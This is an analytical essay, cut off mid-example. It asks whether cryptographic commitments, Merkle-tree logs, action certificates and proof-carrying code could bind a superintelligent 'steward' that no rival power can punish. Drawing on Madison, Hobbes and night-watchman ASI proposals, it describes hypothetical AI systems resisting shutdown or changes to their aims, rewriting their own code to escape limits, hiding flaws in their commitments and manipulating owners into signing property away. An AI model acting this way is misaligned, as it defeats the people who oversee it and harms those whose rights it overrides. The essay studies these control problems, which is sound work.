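# Can provable and tamper-evident commitments replace the power to enforce rights against a superintelligence?

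## Why does a right need an enforcer, and what could take the enforcer's place?

A right is a claim that others have a duty to respect, such as a claim to one's house or to a trial by jury. Most rights have an enforcer. If a neighbour moves a fence onto someone's land, a court can order the neighbour to move it back, and the police can enforce the order. When the government itself violates a right, the enforcer has to be someone else, such as voters who can remove the government, a court it cannot dismiss, soldiers who refuse to obey it, or another state. Each of these has rival power, meaning another party's ability to stop, punish or replace whoever breaks a rule.

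A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every task. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that one such system could become stronger than everyone else put together, which would leave it without a rival, and a few propose building one on purpose as a guardian. A steward is a superintelligence that governs or protects a civilization and that no one else can overpower. Nobody could punish a steward that broke its word. The proposed substitute for punishment is for designers to write the software so that it cannot carry out the forbidden act, attach mathematical proofs of this, and let anyone check them.

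### Parchment and the sword

The best-known argument that written limits on power fail on their own is James Madison's *Federalist No. 48* (1788), written during the campaign to ratify the United States Constitution. Madison asked whether it was enough to define the powers of the legislature, executive and courts precisely and then trust these "parchment barriers". Most of the American states had relied on them, and he thought the results were poor. Virginia's constitution declared that the three departments should stay separate, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature had ended up with all three powers. Judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their posts, so nobody was well placed to resist. The legislature could also exceed its powers by passing a law, which the other two departments were then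 obliged to follow.

Pennsylvania is the more instructive case because it had a body, the Council of Censors, whose job was to check whether the government had kept to the constitution. The council met in 1783 and 1784 and found a long list of breaches. The legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, had violated the right to a jury trial, and had changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed. Madison attributed some of these breaches to the war, but most to the government's poor design.

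Publius (the pen name Madison shared with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay) proposed a remedy five days later in *The Federalist 51*. He argued that the people who run each department need both the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so, so no department should control another's appointments or pay. He wrote, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and held that the defence must match the danger of attack. The same essay considers protecting the weak from the majority through a power that stands apart from society, as hereditary kings were supposed to do. Publius thought this precarious because such a power may side with the majority's injustice or turn on everyone. A steward would be a more extreme case of such a power than any king, since a king relied on soldiers who were also his subjects.

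Thomas Hobbes had reached a harsher conclusion more than a century earlier, in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, he wrote that covenants without the sword "are but Words". He gave six reasons why people cannot live together peacefully without a ruler, as bees and ants do. He noted, among other things, that bees do not compete for honour, that the good of each bee is also the good of the hive, and that bees agree by nature while people agree only by covenant. He argued that people therefore create a sovereign, a common power that can make breaking an agreement painful. This leaves the question of what holds the sovereign to any commitment.

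Hobbes argued that nothing in the civil law can bind the sovereign. The sovereign makes the laws and can repeal them, he wrote in the chapter *Of Civil Laws*, so he can free himself from any law that troubles him whenever he pleases. Someone who can be free at will is already free, and hence "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". Setting the laws above the sovereign doesn't solve the problem, Hobbes argued in *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, because those laws need a judge above him with the power to punish him. That judge is then the real sovereign, who needs a third party to punish him, and so on without end.

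Madison wanted to divide power, while Hobbes thought that dividing it destroys the state, but they agreed that a written limit is about as strong as the force behind it. Hobbes reasoned that whoever can bind himself can also release himself. That is true of promises and laws, which exist only by the will of whoever makes them, but not of every kind of constraint. A man who locks himself in a cell and throws the key out of the window cannot release himself by changing his mind. Hobbes showed that an unrivalled ruler cannot bind himself with words, and engineers have taken up the question of whether such a ruler could bind himself with a mechanism.

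### A safe and an alarm

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep even when keeping it becomes a burden. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Andy Hall, 2026) retells a favourite example of political economists, from the work of Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Before 1688 the English Crown often manipulated the terms of its loans or broke them, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. After the revolution of 1688–89, the king needed Parliament's assent to change taxes or loan terms, and he faced a believable threat of removal if he defied Parliament. This rival power made his promise to repay worth more, because he could no longer break it without risking his throne.

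A household example shows what a commitment would need if nobody else had the power to enforce it. Four flatmates pay their rent in cash, and one of them, who gambles, keeps the money until the first of the month. He promises not to touch it. To back up his promise, he could put the money in a safe with a time lock that nobody can open before the first, or in a box that sets off an alarm on the other flatmates' phones whenever the lid opens.

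The safe gives the flatmates a preventive guarantee, meaning that its design makes the forbidden act impossible. The box is only tamper-evident: interference leaves a trace that others can detect, but the box doesn't stop it. The value of detection depends on what the flatmates can do next, such as taking the cash back or throwing the thief out. If the thief were stronger than the three of them and the police combined, they would learn that the money was gone but couldn't do anything about it. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors also provided detection without prevention. A cryptographic commitment does the same in part. It is a published value that fixes a hidden message so that its author cannot later claim to have chosen a different one. Detection on its own changes little against a steward, so the proposals that matter most here aim at prevention.

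The flatmates still have to trust the safe's lock, steel and clock. Keeping the banknotes in the safe also doesn't ensure that he pays the rent with them. He could leave every note in place until the first of the month and by then owe the whole sum in gambling debts.

### What a proof covers

For software, the nearest thing to inspecting the safe is formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program does what it should. It starts from a specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must or must not do. For a program that keeps a ledger of people's savings, the right "nobody takes your money without your consent" might become: for every account *a*, and every step that the program takes from a state *s* to the next state *s′*, if balance(*a*, *s′*) < balance(*a*, *s*), then the step carries a valid signature from the owner of *a*. A machine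 can work with this rule, but it doesn't mean quite the same thing as the original right. It treats a signature as consent, so a thief who steals the signing key can empty the account without breaking the rule. Rules failed to capture their full intent long before computers. According to Hobbes in *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution*, the people of Athens once made it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis. Solon got around the law by spreading word that he had gone mad and then proposing the war to the crowd in verse.

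A formal proof is a machine-checkable derivation showing that a model of the system, meaning a mathematical description of it, meets its specification. Testing cannot show this, because a ledger with a million accounts has more possible states than anyone could try. A proof instead considers each operation the program can perform. Suppose the specification says that no balance may fall without a signature check. Deposits satisfy this rule because they only raise balances. A transfer lowers one, so the proof must show that no path through the code reaches the subtraction without first passing the check. Fees, refunds and account closures each need their own argument. Once every operation has one, the proof covers every state the program can reach, including those the programmers never thought of. It establishes this only for the model of the program.

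A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects formal proofs. It confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones by a rule on a fixed list. Programmers try to keep the part that does this, called the kernel, very small. Checking a proof is clerical work, even when finding it took years. This is much of why proofs appeal to people who worry about superintelligence. They could accept a proof from a system far cleverer than themselves, even one they distrust, as long as the checker is sound.

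A proof about the model applies to the real machine only if certain things work as assumed. Together, these are called the trusted base. The checker must have no error that lets a false proof through. The compiler must faithfully translate the programmer's code into instructions for the processor, and the processor must carry them out correctly. The trusted base also includes physical assumptions, such as that nobody overheats the chip until it miscalculates or swaps it for another. A proof shifts trust from the steward's character to this trusted base. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the base includes and whether the steward can tamper with any of it.

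### Two night watchmen

All this might be an idle puzzle if nobody wanted a steward. Some people do, for reasons that deserve a hearing. Eric Neyman, in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), starts from a world in which researchers have learned to build aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the aims its builders intend, and in which the United States and China are racing to build the first artificial superintelligence (ASI). That world is still dangerous. Whoever is behind may prefer a nuclear war to a rival's permanent dominance. If, on the other hand, powerful AI spreads widely, small groups may be able to release engineered viruses. Neyman's proposal is that the leading powers jointly build a single superintelligence with one narrow job, keeping the peace. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people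 from violence and theft and does almost nothing else. (Neyman learned afterwards that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking along very similar lines in 2022.)

The watchman would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary crime to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia attacked anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. The greatest threat to this arrangement is another superintelligence, so the watchman would block or audit the training of comparable systems. It would also keep improving itself so that others could safely advance while remaining less capable than it. And it would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure the founding powers had agreed in advance. These last duties more or less follow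 from the job, because a peacekeeper that someone can overpower can't reliably keep the peace.

For the powers to trust the watchman, Neyman wants an agreed text of its duties and enough openness about its training for each side to see that the other has not slipped in a hidden instruction. Neyman doubts that the world will get all of that and thinks something about half as good is a reasonable expectation. That seems inadequate for a treaty that no country can leave on its own, though it might be enough for one that a country can leave. One commenter on the proposal asked what new commitment mechanisms would add, since states can already agree to use nuclear weapons on whoever breaks a deal. But that threat is rival power, and the watchman's whole purpose is to remove rival power. Another commenter came closer to the difficulty by pointing out that war is the last resort behind today's bargaining,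 so if the watchman bans it, a great deal depends on what the new last resort is.

*A nightwatchman on every probe*, published by the research group Forethought on 26 August 2026, takes up a suggestion from a supplement to the *AI 2040* scenario and extends the idea to the settlement of other stars. On Earth the law can rely on punishing people after the fact, but that doesn't work across galaxies. If an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, its neighbours may need millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response, and each would rather leave the job to somebody else. Some harms would allow no response at all. A reckless colony might trigger false vacuum decay, a speculative physical process in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys every particle inside it. Other colonies might create suffering on an astronomical scale behind defences that no neighbour could breach.

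Forethought therefore wants enforcement on the spot and in advance. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman with decisive military superiority in any colony the probe founded. The nightwatchman would watch industrial build-up and the creation of new AI systems, audit how people use computing power, and stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. A short universal code would require colonists to respect property rights and forbid them to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering, but would otherwise let them live as they liked.

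Forethought calls for an "unchallengeable" system in every inhabited star system, with 100% reliability. At the scale it describes, billions of galaxies with millions of star systems in each, even a tiny failure rate would produce many failures. If each of a million billion star systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance of going badly wrong, about a thousand would. The nightwatchmen face the same problem of scale. If they all run identical software, one bug disables or corrupts all of them at once, but if their designs differ, it is more likely that at least one design is faulty. Forethought acknowledges this trade-off and does not claim to have solved it. It also acknowledges the risk of permanently locking in a bad code.

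The authors write that nobody should trust a government with such power today. They expect that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with exactly specified remits, with backups, error correction and formally verified software among the ingredients. If strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code turn out to be impossible, they "would probably oppose it". They give little argument for their expectation, although the rest of the proposal depends on it.

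### Charters, property and force

Political economists object to any charter that the powerful party administers for itself. Hall, who studies constitutional design, raised this objection in January 2026 about a more modest document, the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Hall admired the text but denied that it was a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, can rewrite it at any time, and cannot be overruled by any outside body if it abandons its own principles. Hall compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and the abolition of torture but whose successors were not bound by his beliefs. Hall proposes a conventional remedy, starting with an external board of five to seven members who would have access to safety evaluations and the authority to delay a release for 90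 days. Hall adds that such arrangements have to exist before the capability arrives, because a developer with a decisive lead may be able to neutralise any check on its power.

The objection is stronger against a steward, since there could be no board. A steward would interpret and enforce its own charter, which by Hall's standard would make it an enlightened despot at best. A defender of built-in guarantees can accept nearly all of this and still point out that Hall's complaint depends on Anthropic's freedom to rewrite the text, so it would not apply to a steward that had no way to rewrite or override its code. Hall's research on how decentralized cryptocurrency protocols can bind their own founders gives this reply some support. It remains disputed whether a superintelligence could ever be bound in this way.

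Writers on AI and economics have had a similar dispute about property. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, works out what happens to inequality once machines replace all labour, and ends with investors owning galaxies. A reply titled *dos capital* sets out the essay's unstated assumptions, including that everyone will respect private property indefinitely and at any scale. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared such faith in legal title to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Another essay, *on owning galaxies*, argues in more detail that property rights are entries in government databases and have always depended on violence or the threat of it. Its example is the Aztecs, who owned a great deal of gold until the Spanish took it. The essay adds that even an AI that respected contracts to the letter could surely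 find a legal way to get people to sign everything over to it.

Guive Assadi disagrees in *The case for AI property rights*, which argues for letting AI systems own things because owners have a stake in the rules of ownership. He argues that expropriation looks unattractive even when it would be easy, since everyone fears being next once it becomes normal. In AXRP's podcast episode *48* (2026), Assadi extends this to killing, arguing that AIs that relied on the property system would not murder or rob humans because doing so would undermine something very valuable to them. The argument has force in a world of many AIs with roughly equal strength, where it is a commercial version of Madison's idea that ambition can counteract ambition. But *dos capital* objects that even there, the AIs might agree among themselves to expropriate only the humans, as dominant groups have often done to weaker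 ones. The argument has almost no force for a steward, because nobody is in a position to expropriate it.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, defended a different route in the comments under *on owning galaxies*. Companies already train their models to follow written instructions that include obeying the law. He suggested, as one scenario among many, that if this training keeps working up to superintelligence, property could survive because no one found the time or the allies to replace the existing order. The opposing reply was that training a chatbot to act on a document is a long way from producing a superintelligence that wants to follow it when it could do otherwise. Unlike Assadi's route, which needs rivals, Alexander's depends on the superintelligence having a good character, which nobody yet knows how to confirm.

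A built-in guarantee would need neither, but it depends on three other conditions. First, engineers must be able to build it so that even a system cleverer than they are cannot perform the forbidden act on real hardware. Second, the specification must capture what people meant by the right. For example, a steward that talked every owner into signing everything away would still satisfy the ledger's signature rule. Third, the guarantee must last even when the steward rewrites itself or builds a successor. Hobbes's sovereign was not bound by the law because he could repeal it whenever he liked, and a machine that can edit its own code is likewise not bound by that code unless something prevents the edit.

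## What can a cryptographic commitment prevent, and what can it only reveal?

Stopping a steward from breaking a rule is much harder than making sure it cannot later deny what the rule was or what it did. Cryptographers have had good tools for preventing such denials for decades. Most start from a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a hash in a fraction of a second. Nobody knows a practical way to find a collision, meaning two different messages with the same hash, although collisions must exist because there are more possible messages than hashes.

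### Tossing a coin by telephone

Suppose Ana and Ben want to toss a coin over the telephone to decide who pays for dinner. Ben can't see the coin, so they use a commit-and-reveal scheme:

1. Ana tosses the coin and writes down the result, say "heads", followed by a long random number.
2. She hashes the whole line and sends Ben the hash, which is her commitment.
3. Ben calls heads or tails.
4. Ana sends him the original line. Ben hashes it himself and checks that he gets the same string as before.

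The random number stops Ben from cheating by hashing "heads" and "tails" himself and seeing which one matches. Cryptographers call a commitment *hiding* if the receiver can learn nothing about the message from it before the reveal, and *binding* if the sender cannot open it as two different messages. Either property can be perfect, meaning it holds even against someone with unlimited computing power, or computational, meaning it holds only while some calculation takes too long for anyone to finish.

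Ana can still hang up at step 4. She can also reveal the toss honestly, lose, and refuse to buy dinner. Ben would then have strong evidence that he won, but the scheme gives him no way to make her buy it.

### Why no scheme is perfect in both ways

If Ana's commitment is perfectly hiding, Ben cannot tell heads from tails however long he computes. So there must be one random number that turns "heads" into the commitment she sent and another that turns "tails" into the same commitment. (If only one of them existed, Ben could find out which by trying every number.) But then Ana, with unlimited computing power, could find both numbers and open her commitment either way, so it is not perfectly binding. A notary who kept the message in a locked drawer could provide both properties, but against a steward this would work only if the steward couldn't open the drawer.

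When a steward with enormous computing power makes a commitment to people, the people need it to be binding. It therefore makes sense to require perfect binding and let the hiding depend on a hard calculation. ElGamal commitments meet this requirement. Pedersen commitments, a standard scheme, do not, because their hiding is perfect but their binding is only computational. Both schemes use arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number, and small numbers are enough to show the difference between them.

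To make a Pedersen commitment to a message *m*, the sender picks a secret random number *r* and publishes the remainder when *g*ᵐ × *h*ʳ is divided by a prime, where *g*, *h* and the prime are public. With the prime 23, *g* = 2 and *h* = 9, choosing *m* = 3 and *r* = 4 gives 2³ × 9⁴ = 52,488, which leaves a remainder of 2. Every message from 0 to 10 has some *r* that gives the same remainder, so the published 2 does not reveal which of them the sender chose. But a sender who knows that 9 is the remainder of 2⁵ can compute these alternatives, such as *m* = 7 and *r* = 1, since 2⁷ × 9 = 1,152 also leaves 2. In real use the prime has hundreds of digits, and finding the hidden exponent (here 5) is the discrete logarithm problem, which ordinary computers cannot solve at that size by any published method. A steward that could solve it could open its commitment as any message it chose.

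An ElGamal commitment adds a second published number, the remainder of *g*ʳ. In the example, the pair is 16 and 2. Among the exponents from 0 to 10, after which the remainders repeat, only *r* = 4 gives 16. With *r* fixed, only *m* = 3 gives 2. The false opening with *r* = 1 fails because 2¹ is 2, not 16. Greater intelligence doesn't help the sender, because there is no second opening to find. But the second number also lets anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem recover *r* and read the message.

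Perfect binding also requires longer commitments. A scheme with fewer possible commitments than messages must give two messages the same commitment, so a 256-bit hash of a thousand-page charter can only be computationally binding. This hardly matters for the charter, because it isn't secret and people can keep many complete copies. Commitments are more useful for things a steward has a reason to keep private for a while, such as a lottery seed or the list of places it will inspect next month.

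### A log that shows its own alterations

Publishing a separate commitment for every decision a government makes would become unmanageable. In the late 1970s Ralph Merkle devised a way to summarise a long list of records in one short value. His method, now called a Merkle tree, hashes the records in pairs, then repeats this with the resulting hashes until only one remains, called the root.

Suppose a steward reports that it has requisitioned 43, 15, 62 and 20 homes in four districts. A toy hash combines two numbers by adding three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits. The first pair gives 3 × 43 + 7 × 15 = 234, so its hash is 34. The second pair gives 326, so its hash is 26. Combining 34 and 26 the same way gives 284, so the root is 84, which the residents write down. A month later the steward changes the third figure from 62 to 52.

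| Log | Entries | Middle values | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43, 15, 62, 20 | 34, 26 | 84 |
| One entry altered | 43, 15, 52, 20 | 34, 96 | 74 |
| Two entries altered to match | 43, 15, 52, 10 | 34, 26 | 84 |

The root is now 74, and anyone who kept the old one knows that somebody has edited the log. A resident of the third district can also check that the log includes her district's figure without seeing all the others. She can recompute the root from her own 62 using only the 20 and the 34. If the log had a billion entries, she would need about 30 such values. The operator can prove in a similar way that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries at the end.

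In the last row of the table, the hash function is so weak that the steward can change two entries together and keep the root at 84. This is a collision, and nobody knows how to produce one with SHA-256. The log also has limits that no hash function can fix. Someone must keep the old roots where the steward cannot replace them, and people must compare roots with one another, or the steward could show each district a different log. If the steward enters a false figure of 52 at the start, the log will preserve that false figure.

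### Certificates for actions

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes checking an AI agent's important actions before they happen. The agent would have to attach to each one a short proof that it satisfies an agreed policy. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program includes a proof that it is safe to run.

Gabbay's method translates the policy into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. "*x* equals *y*" becomes (*x* − *y*)². "*A* and *B*" becomes *A* + *B*, which is zero only when both parts are zero, and "*A* or *B*" becomes *A* × *B*, which is zero when at least one of them is. Suppose a steward may take a plot of land only if it pays the assessed value *v*, and only if the owner has consented (code 1) or a jury has approved (code 2). With payment *c* and code *k*, the rule becomes:

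(*c* − *v*)² + (*k* − 1)² × (*k* − 2)² = 0

If the plot is worth 300, the steward pays 300, and a jury has approved, the left side is 0 and the action passes. A payment of 290 gives 100, and a made-up code of 3 gives 4, so both fail. The agent then produces a cryptographic proof that it has data for which the expression is zero. The system that receives the request checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails. It needn't trust the agent or redo the agent's work, and the proof can hide private details such as the jurors' names.

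As Gabbay stresses, such a certificate proves only that the encoded condition was met. It doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the compiler translated it correctly. In the example, the arithmetic doesn't show that a jury met.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) adds a commitment so that nobody can invent the justification afterwards. An AI system returns an answer with a formal proof that the answer follows from the inputs and the published rules. The user runs an independent checker and then, before acting, commits the question, rules, answer, proof, checker version and time to an append-only ledger. The proof stays private until an audit. The researchers built working versions for computing taxes, checking the compliance of self-driving cars and making recommendations transparent. The scheme does not cover free-form prose, the authenticity of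 the inputs or the correctness of the rules. Although the paper's title refers to superintelligence, the scheme also assumes a user who has to answer to an auditor, either a person subject to the law or an AI agent bound by smart contracts.

In Gabbay's design, prevention comes from the system that refuses uncertified actions. A bank, for example, can refuse a payment that arrives without a certificate. But a steward that wants a plot of land can send its own bulldozers, and the lack of a certificate stops them only if someone built them to require one and the steward cannot rebuild them.

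Certifying how a steward reached its decisions would be harder still. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) measured the overhead of proving cryptographically that a neural network ran as stated, without revealing its private data. The overhead was between 110 and 190 times for each of the network's non-linear steps. That is bearable for an occasional check on a small model, but it would be a heavy burden if everything a superintelligence computes had to be proved this way.

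### Proofs that hold against anyone

In some proof systems, no prover, however clever, has more than a tiny chance of getting a false claim accepted. Suppose Ana tells Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben holds them behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to Ana and asks whether he did. She can always tell if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is one in 1,048,576. A superintelligence in Ana's place would do no better, as long as it couldn't see or predict the coin toss. Cryptographers reserve the word "proof" for systems of this kind.

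Short certificates like Gabbay's usually rely on a succinct argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. In one common design, the prover writes out a long table of the whole computation, publishes its Merkle root, and opens a few entries that the checker picks at random. A prover that can find collisions doesn't need a consistent table. As in the last row of the table above, it can open the root 84 to show either 62 or 52, depending on which value the check requires. Because a certificate has to work without interaction between prover and checker, designers usually replace the checker's coin tosses with the output of a hash function. The prover can then retry in private until the tosses come out in its favour. With 20 tosses that would take about a million attempts, so real systems use enough randomness to make the search infeasible for any known computer.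 False certificates still exist, so security depends on how hard they are to find.

A full formal proof of the kind Avni and colleagues use has no such weakness, because a correct checker will reject a false proof no matter who wrote it. However, a full proof is longer and less private. People dealing with a steward would do better to demand the full proof whenever they are able to check it, and to treat the short one as a convenience.

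### The fall of HAWK

This caution is necessary because the hard calculations might not stay hard, and mathematicians have proved almost nothing to guarantee that they will. benwr (2026) explains in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that cryptographers rely on problems they suspect are difficult because nobody has found an easy method, and that somebody could find one at any time.

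HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was a candidate for a United States standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found an attack that roughly halved the scheme's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. But restoring its strength would have meant doubling the size of its keys, and small size had been its selling point. According to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*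 (2026), the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public announcement, although they had known of the attack since June. In the discussion thread about the attack, another researcher disclosed a weaker one, found by a different route with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. This is worrying for any scheme that people trust because of how many experts have tried to break it, since there have never been very many such experts. Green is less worried about symmetric ciphers, which scramble data with a shared key and whose messy structure gives an attacker little to work with. He is less confident about public-key schemes, which need a neat mathematical structure to work. Common hash functions such as SHA-256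 are messy in much the same way as symmetric ciphers, so a plain hash commitment is probably harder to break than a certificate that depends on structured mathematics. Anthropic found only small improvements, under tenfold, in attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies said that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat, and they moved the replacement of their own systems up to the first half of 2027. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes another Anthropic result, an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the mathematical problems behind the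 newer generation of schemes.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. That seems right for ordinary users, because researchers who find a flaw publish it and everyone moves to a better scheme. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to switch algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. This remedy works much less well against a steward. HAWK's prospective users learned of its weakness because the finders reported it. A steward that found a flaw in its own commitment scheme would have every reason to keep quiet, and people couldn't move to a new scheme unless the steward agreed to commit again.

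### The missing penalty

If a steward makes a perfectly binding cryptographic commitment to a charter, it can never pass off a different charter as the original, but it can still break the charter. The mathematics protects only the record of the promise, so Hobbes's complaint about a ruler who is "bound to himself only" applies in full.

Economists have a simple way to work out what a record is worth. Let *G* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the probability that others detect it, and *S* the sanction, meaning the loss they can then impose. Someone who cares only about the expected result will break the rule when

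*G* > *p* × *S*

Suppose a club treasurer could steal $100,000. If auditors catch one thief in five and courts impose losses worth $400,000 on those caught, the expected penalty is $80,000, and the theft pays. A tamper-evident ledger doesn't block the theft, but if it raises the chance of detection to 95%, the expected penalty becomes $380,000, and the theft no longer pays.

If a perfect log reveals every violation a steward commits (*p* = 1) but nobody can punish the steward (*S* = 0), the expected penalty is 1 × 0 = 0, and a violation that gains the steward even one cent is worth committing. A worse log would make no difference, because each extra percentage point of detection adds *S*/100 to the expected penalty, which is zero when *S* = 0.

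People could sanction a steward without a court or an army if it wants something that only willing people can give, such as their company or their honest advice. If the steward values this at the equivalent of $50,000, a perfect log would deter any violation worth less than that to it. This threat may protect people against petty abuses, but it is weakest where the steward has most to gain. Another suggestion is to make the steward deposit money that it forfeits automatically if the log shows a breach. That works only if the steward cannot take the money back and needs money to get what it wants.

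The calculation also assumes that the steward is purely self-interested. A steward that wanted to keep its promises would not need deterring, but it could still use a public log to show sceptical people that it had behaved well.

### Who punished Symantec?

The web's certificate system is a useful test because it has both excellent public logs and separate institutions that can punish. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, which states that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. For years, browsers accepted a certificate for any site from any authority they trusted. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a false certificate for Google's sites, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate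 Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs built on Merkle trees. Website owners can check these logs for certificates they never requested.

People soon used the logs to find problems at Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities. In 2015 Google found that Symantec's staff had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission, and it told Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017 the security researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs and reported more than a hundred further suspect certificates. Google's engineers investigated and concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that 127 certificates had been wrongly issued.

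Google then announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages. Chrome began to reject certificates issued before June 2016 in April 2018, and the rest from Symantec's old system in October 2018. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adopted a similar plan. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, in a deal announced in August 2017.

The logs did not prevent any of Symantec's bad certificates. They raised *p*, and the browser makers supplied *S*, which was very large because hardly anyone will buy a certificate that browsers reject. Browser makers also enforce the logging itself. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to carry evidence of logging, so an authority that skips the logs cannot sell new certificates that Chrome will accept. If Symantec had also owned every browser, Ayer could still have found the bad certificates,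 but the company could have ignored him.

### Evidence as a rallying point

A defender of public logs can reply that many weak parties may be able to enforce rights without a strong one if they act together, which requires agreeing on when to act. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the protection of rights as this kind of coordination problem among citizens. He argues that limits on government last only when they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them. He applies this argument to England's Glorious Revolution.

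A small example shows how evidence could matter. A king can seize property worth 3 from each of two provinces, and rebelling costs a province 1. If both rebel, the king falls and each loses only the cost of rebelling. If one rebels alone, the king crushes it, and it loses 4 (its property and the cost of rebelling). A province that submits loses 3 whatever the other does. Each province therefore does best by doing the same as the other. If a province believes the other will rebel with probability *q*, its expected loss from rebelling is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4, or 4 − 3*q*. When *q* is more than one third, this is less than the 3 it would lose by submitting.

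A tamper-evident log can raise *q* above that threshold. Both provinces see the same breach, and each knows that the other has seen it, so the king cannot tell one that nothing happened and the other that the first deserved it. A king who expects them to rebel together will leave their property alone. Logs help less when the king robs one province and shares the proceeds with the other, because better evidence of the theft gives the favoured province no reason to give up its share. Weingast's model includes asymmetries between citizens, which make it hard for them to coordinate on their own.

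Against a steward, the example changes in one way. If both provinces rebel, the steward crushes both. Each province then loses 4 by rebelling and 3 by submitting, whatever the other does. The loss from rebelling no longer depends on *q*, so submitting remains the better choice even if everyone shares perfect evidence. People could also apply pressure without violence, through a general strike, if a superintelligence still needed them to run its power stations and chip factories. Public logs could help them decide when to strike. But people would then still have rival power over the superintelligence, so it would not yet be a steward.

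## How could software and hardware make a violation impossible?

Even a perfect record of violations won't deter a steward that nobody can punish, so a right held against the steward needs a barrier that stops a decision to violate it from taking effect. Programmers have built small barriers of this kind since the 1990s to let computers safely run programs written by strangers.

### A program that arrives with its proof

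The core of an operating system controls everything else on the computer. Some programs run faster inside that core, but a faulty or malicious one can wreck the whole machine from there. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed admitting such programs if they came with a formal proof that they were safe. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), set out the method in detail:

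1. The host, meaning whoever will run the program, publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations a visiting program may perform and the conditions for each.
2. The program's producer compiles it into machine instructions and constructs a proof that they obey the policy.
3. The host's checker works out from the delivered instructions what must be true for them to obey the policy, and confirms that the attached proof establishes it.
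4. If the proof passes, the host runs the program as often as it likes with no further checks. If the proof fails, the program never runs.

Take a program that adds up the first *n* numbers in a list. The list fills memory slots 0 to 9, and slot 10 holds somebody's password. The policy allows visitors to read slots 0 to 9 only, and the host promises that *n* will be at most 10. The program keeps a counter *i*, which starts at 0, and while *i* < *n* it reads slot *i* and adds one to the counter. When the checker reaches the read instruction, it demands a proof of this statement:

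if 0 ≤ *i*, *i* < *n* and *n* ≤ 10, then 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9

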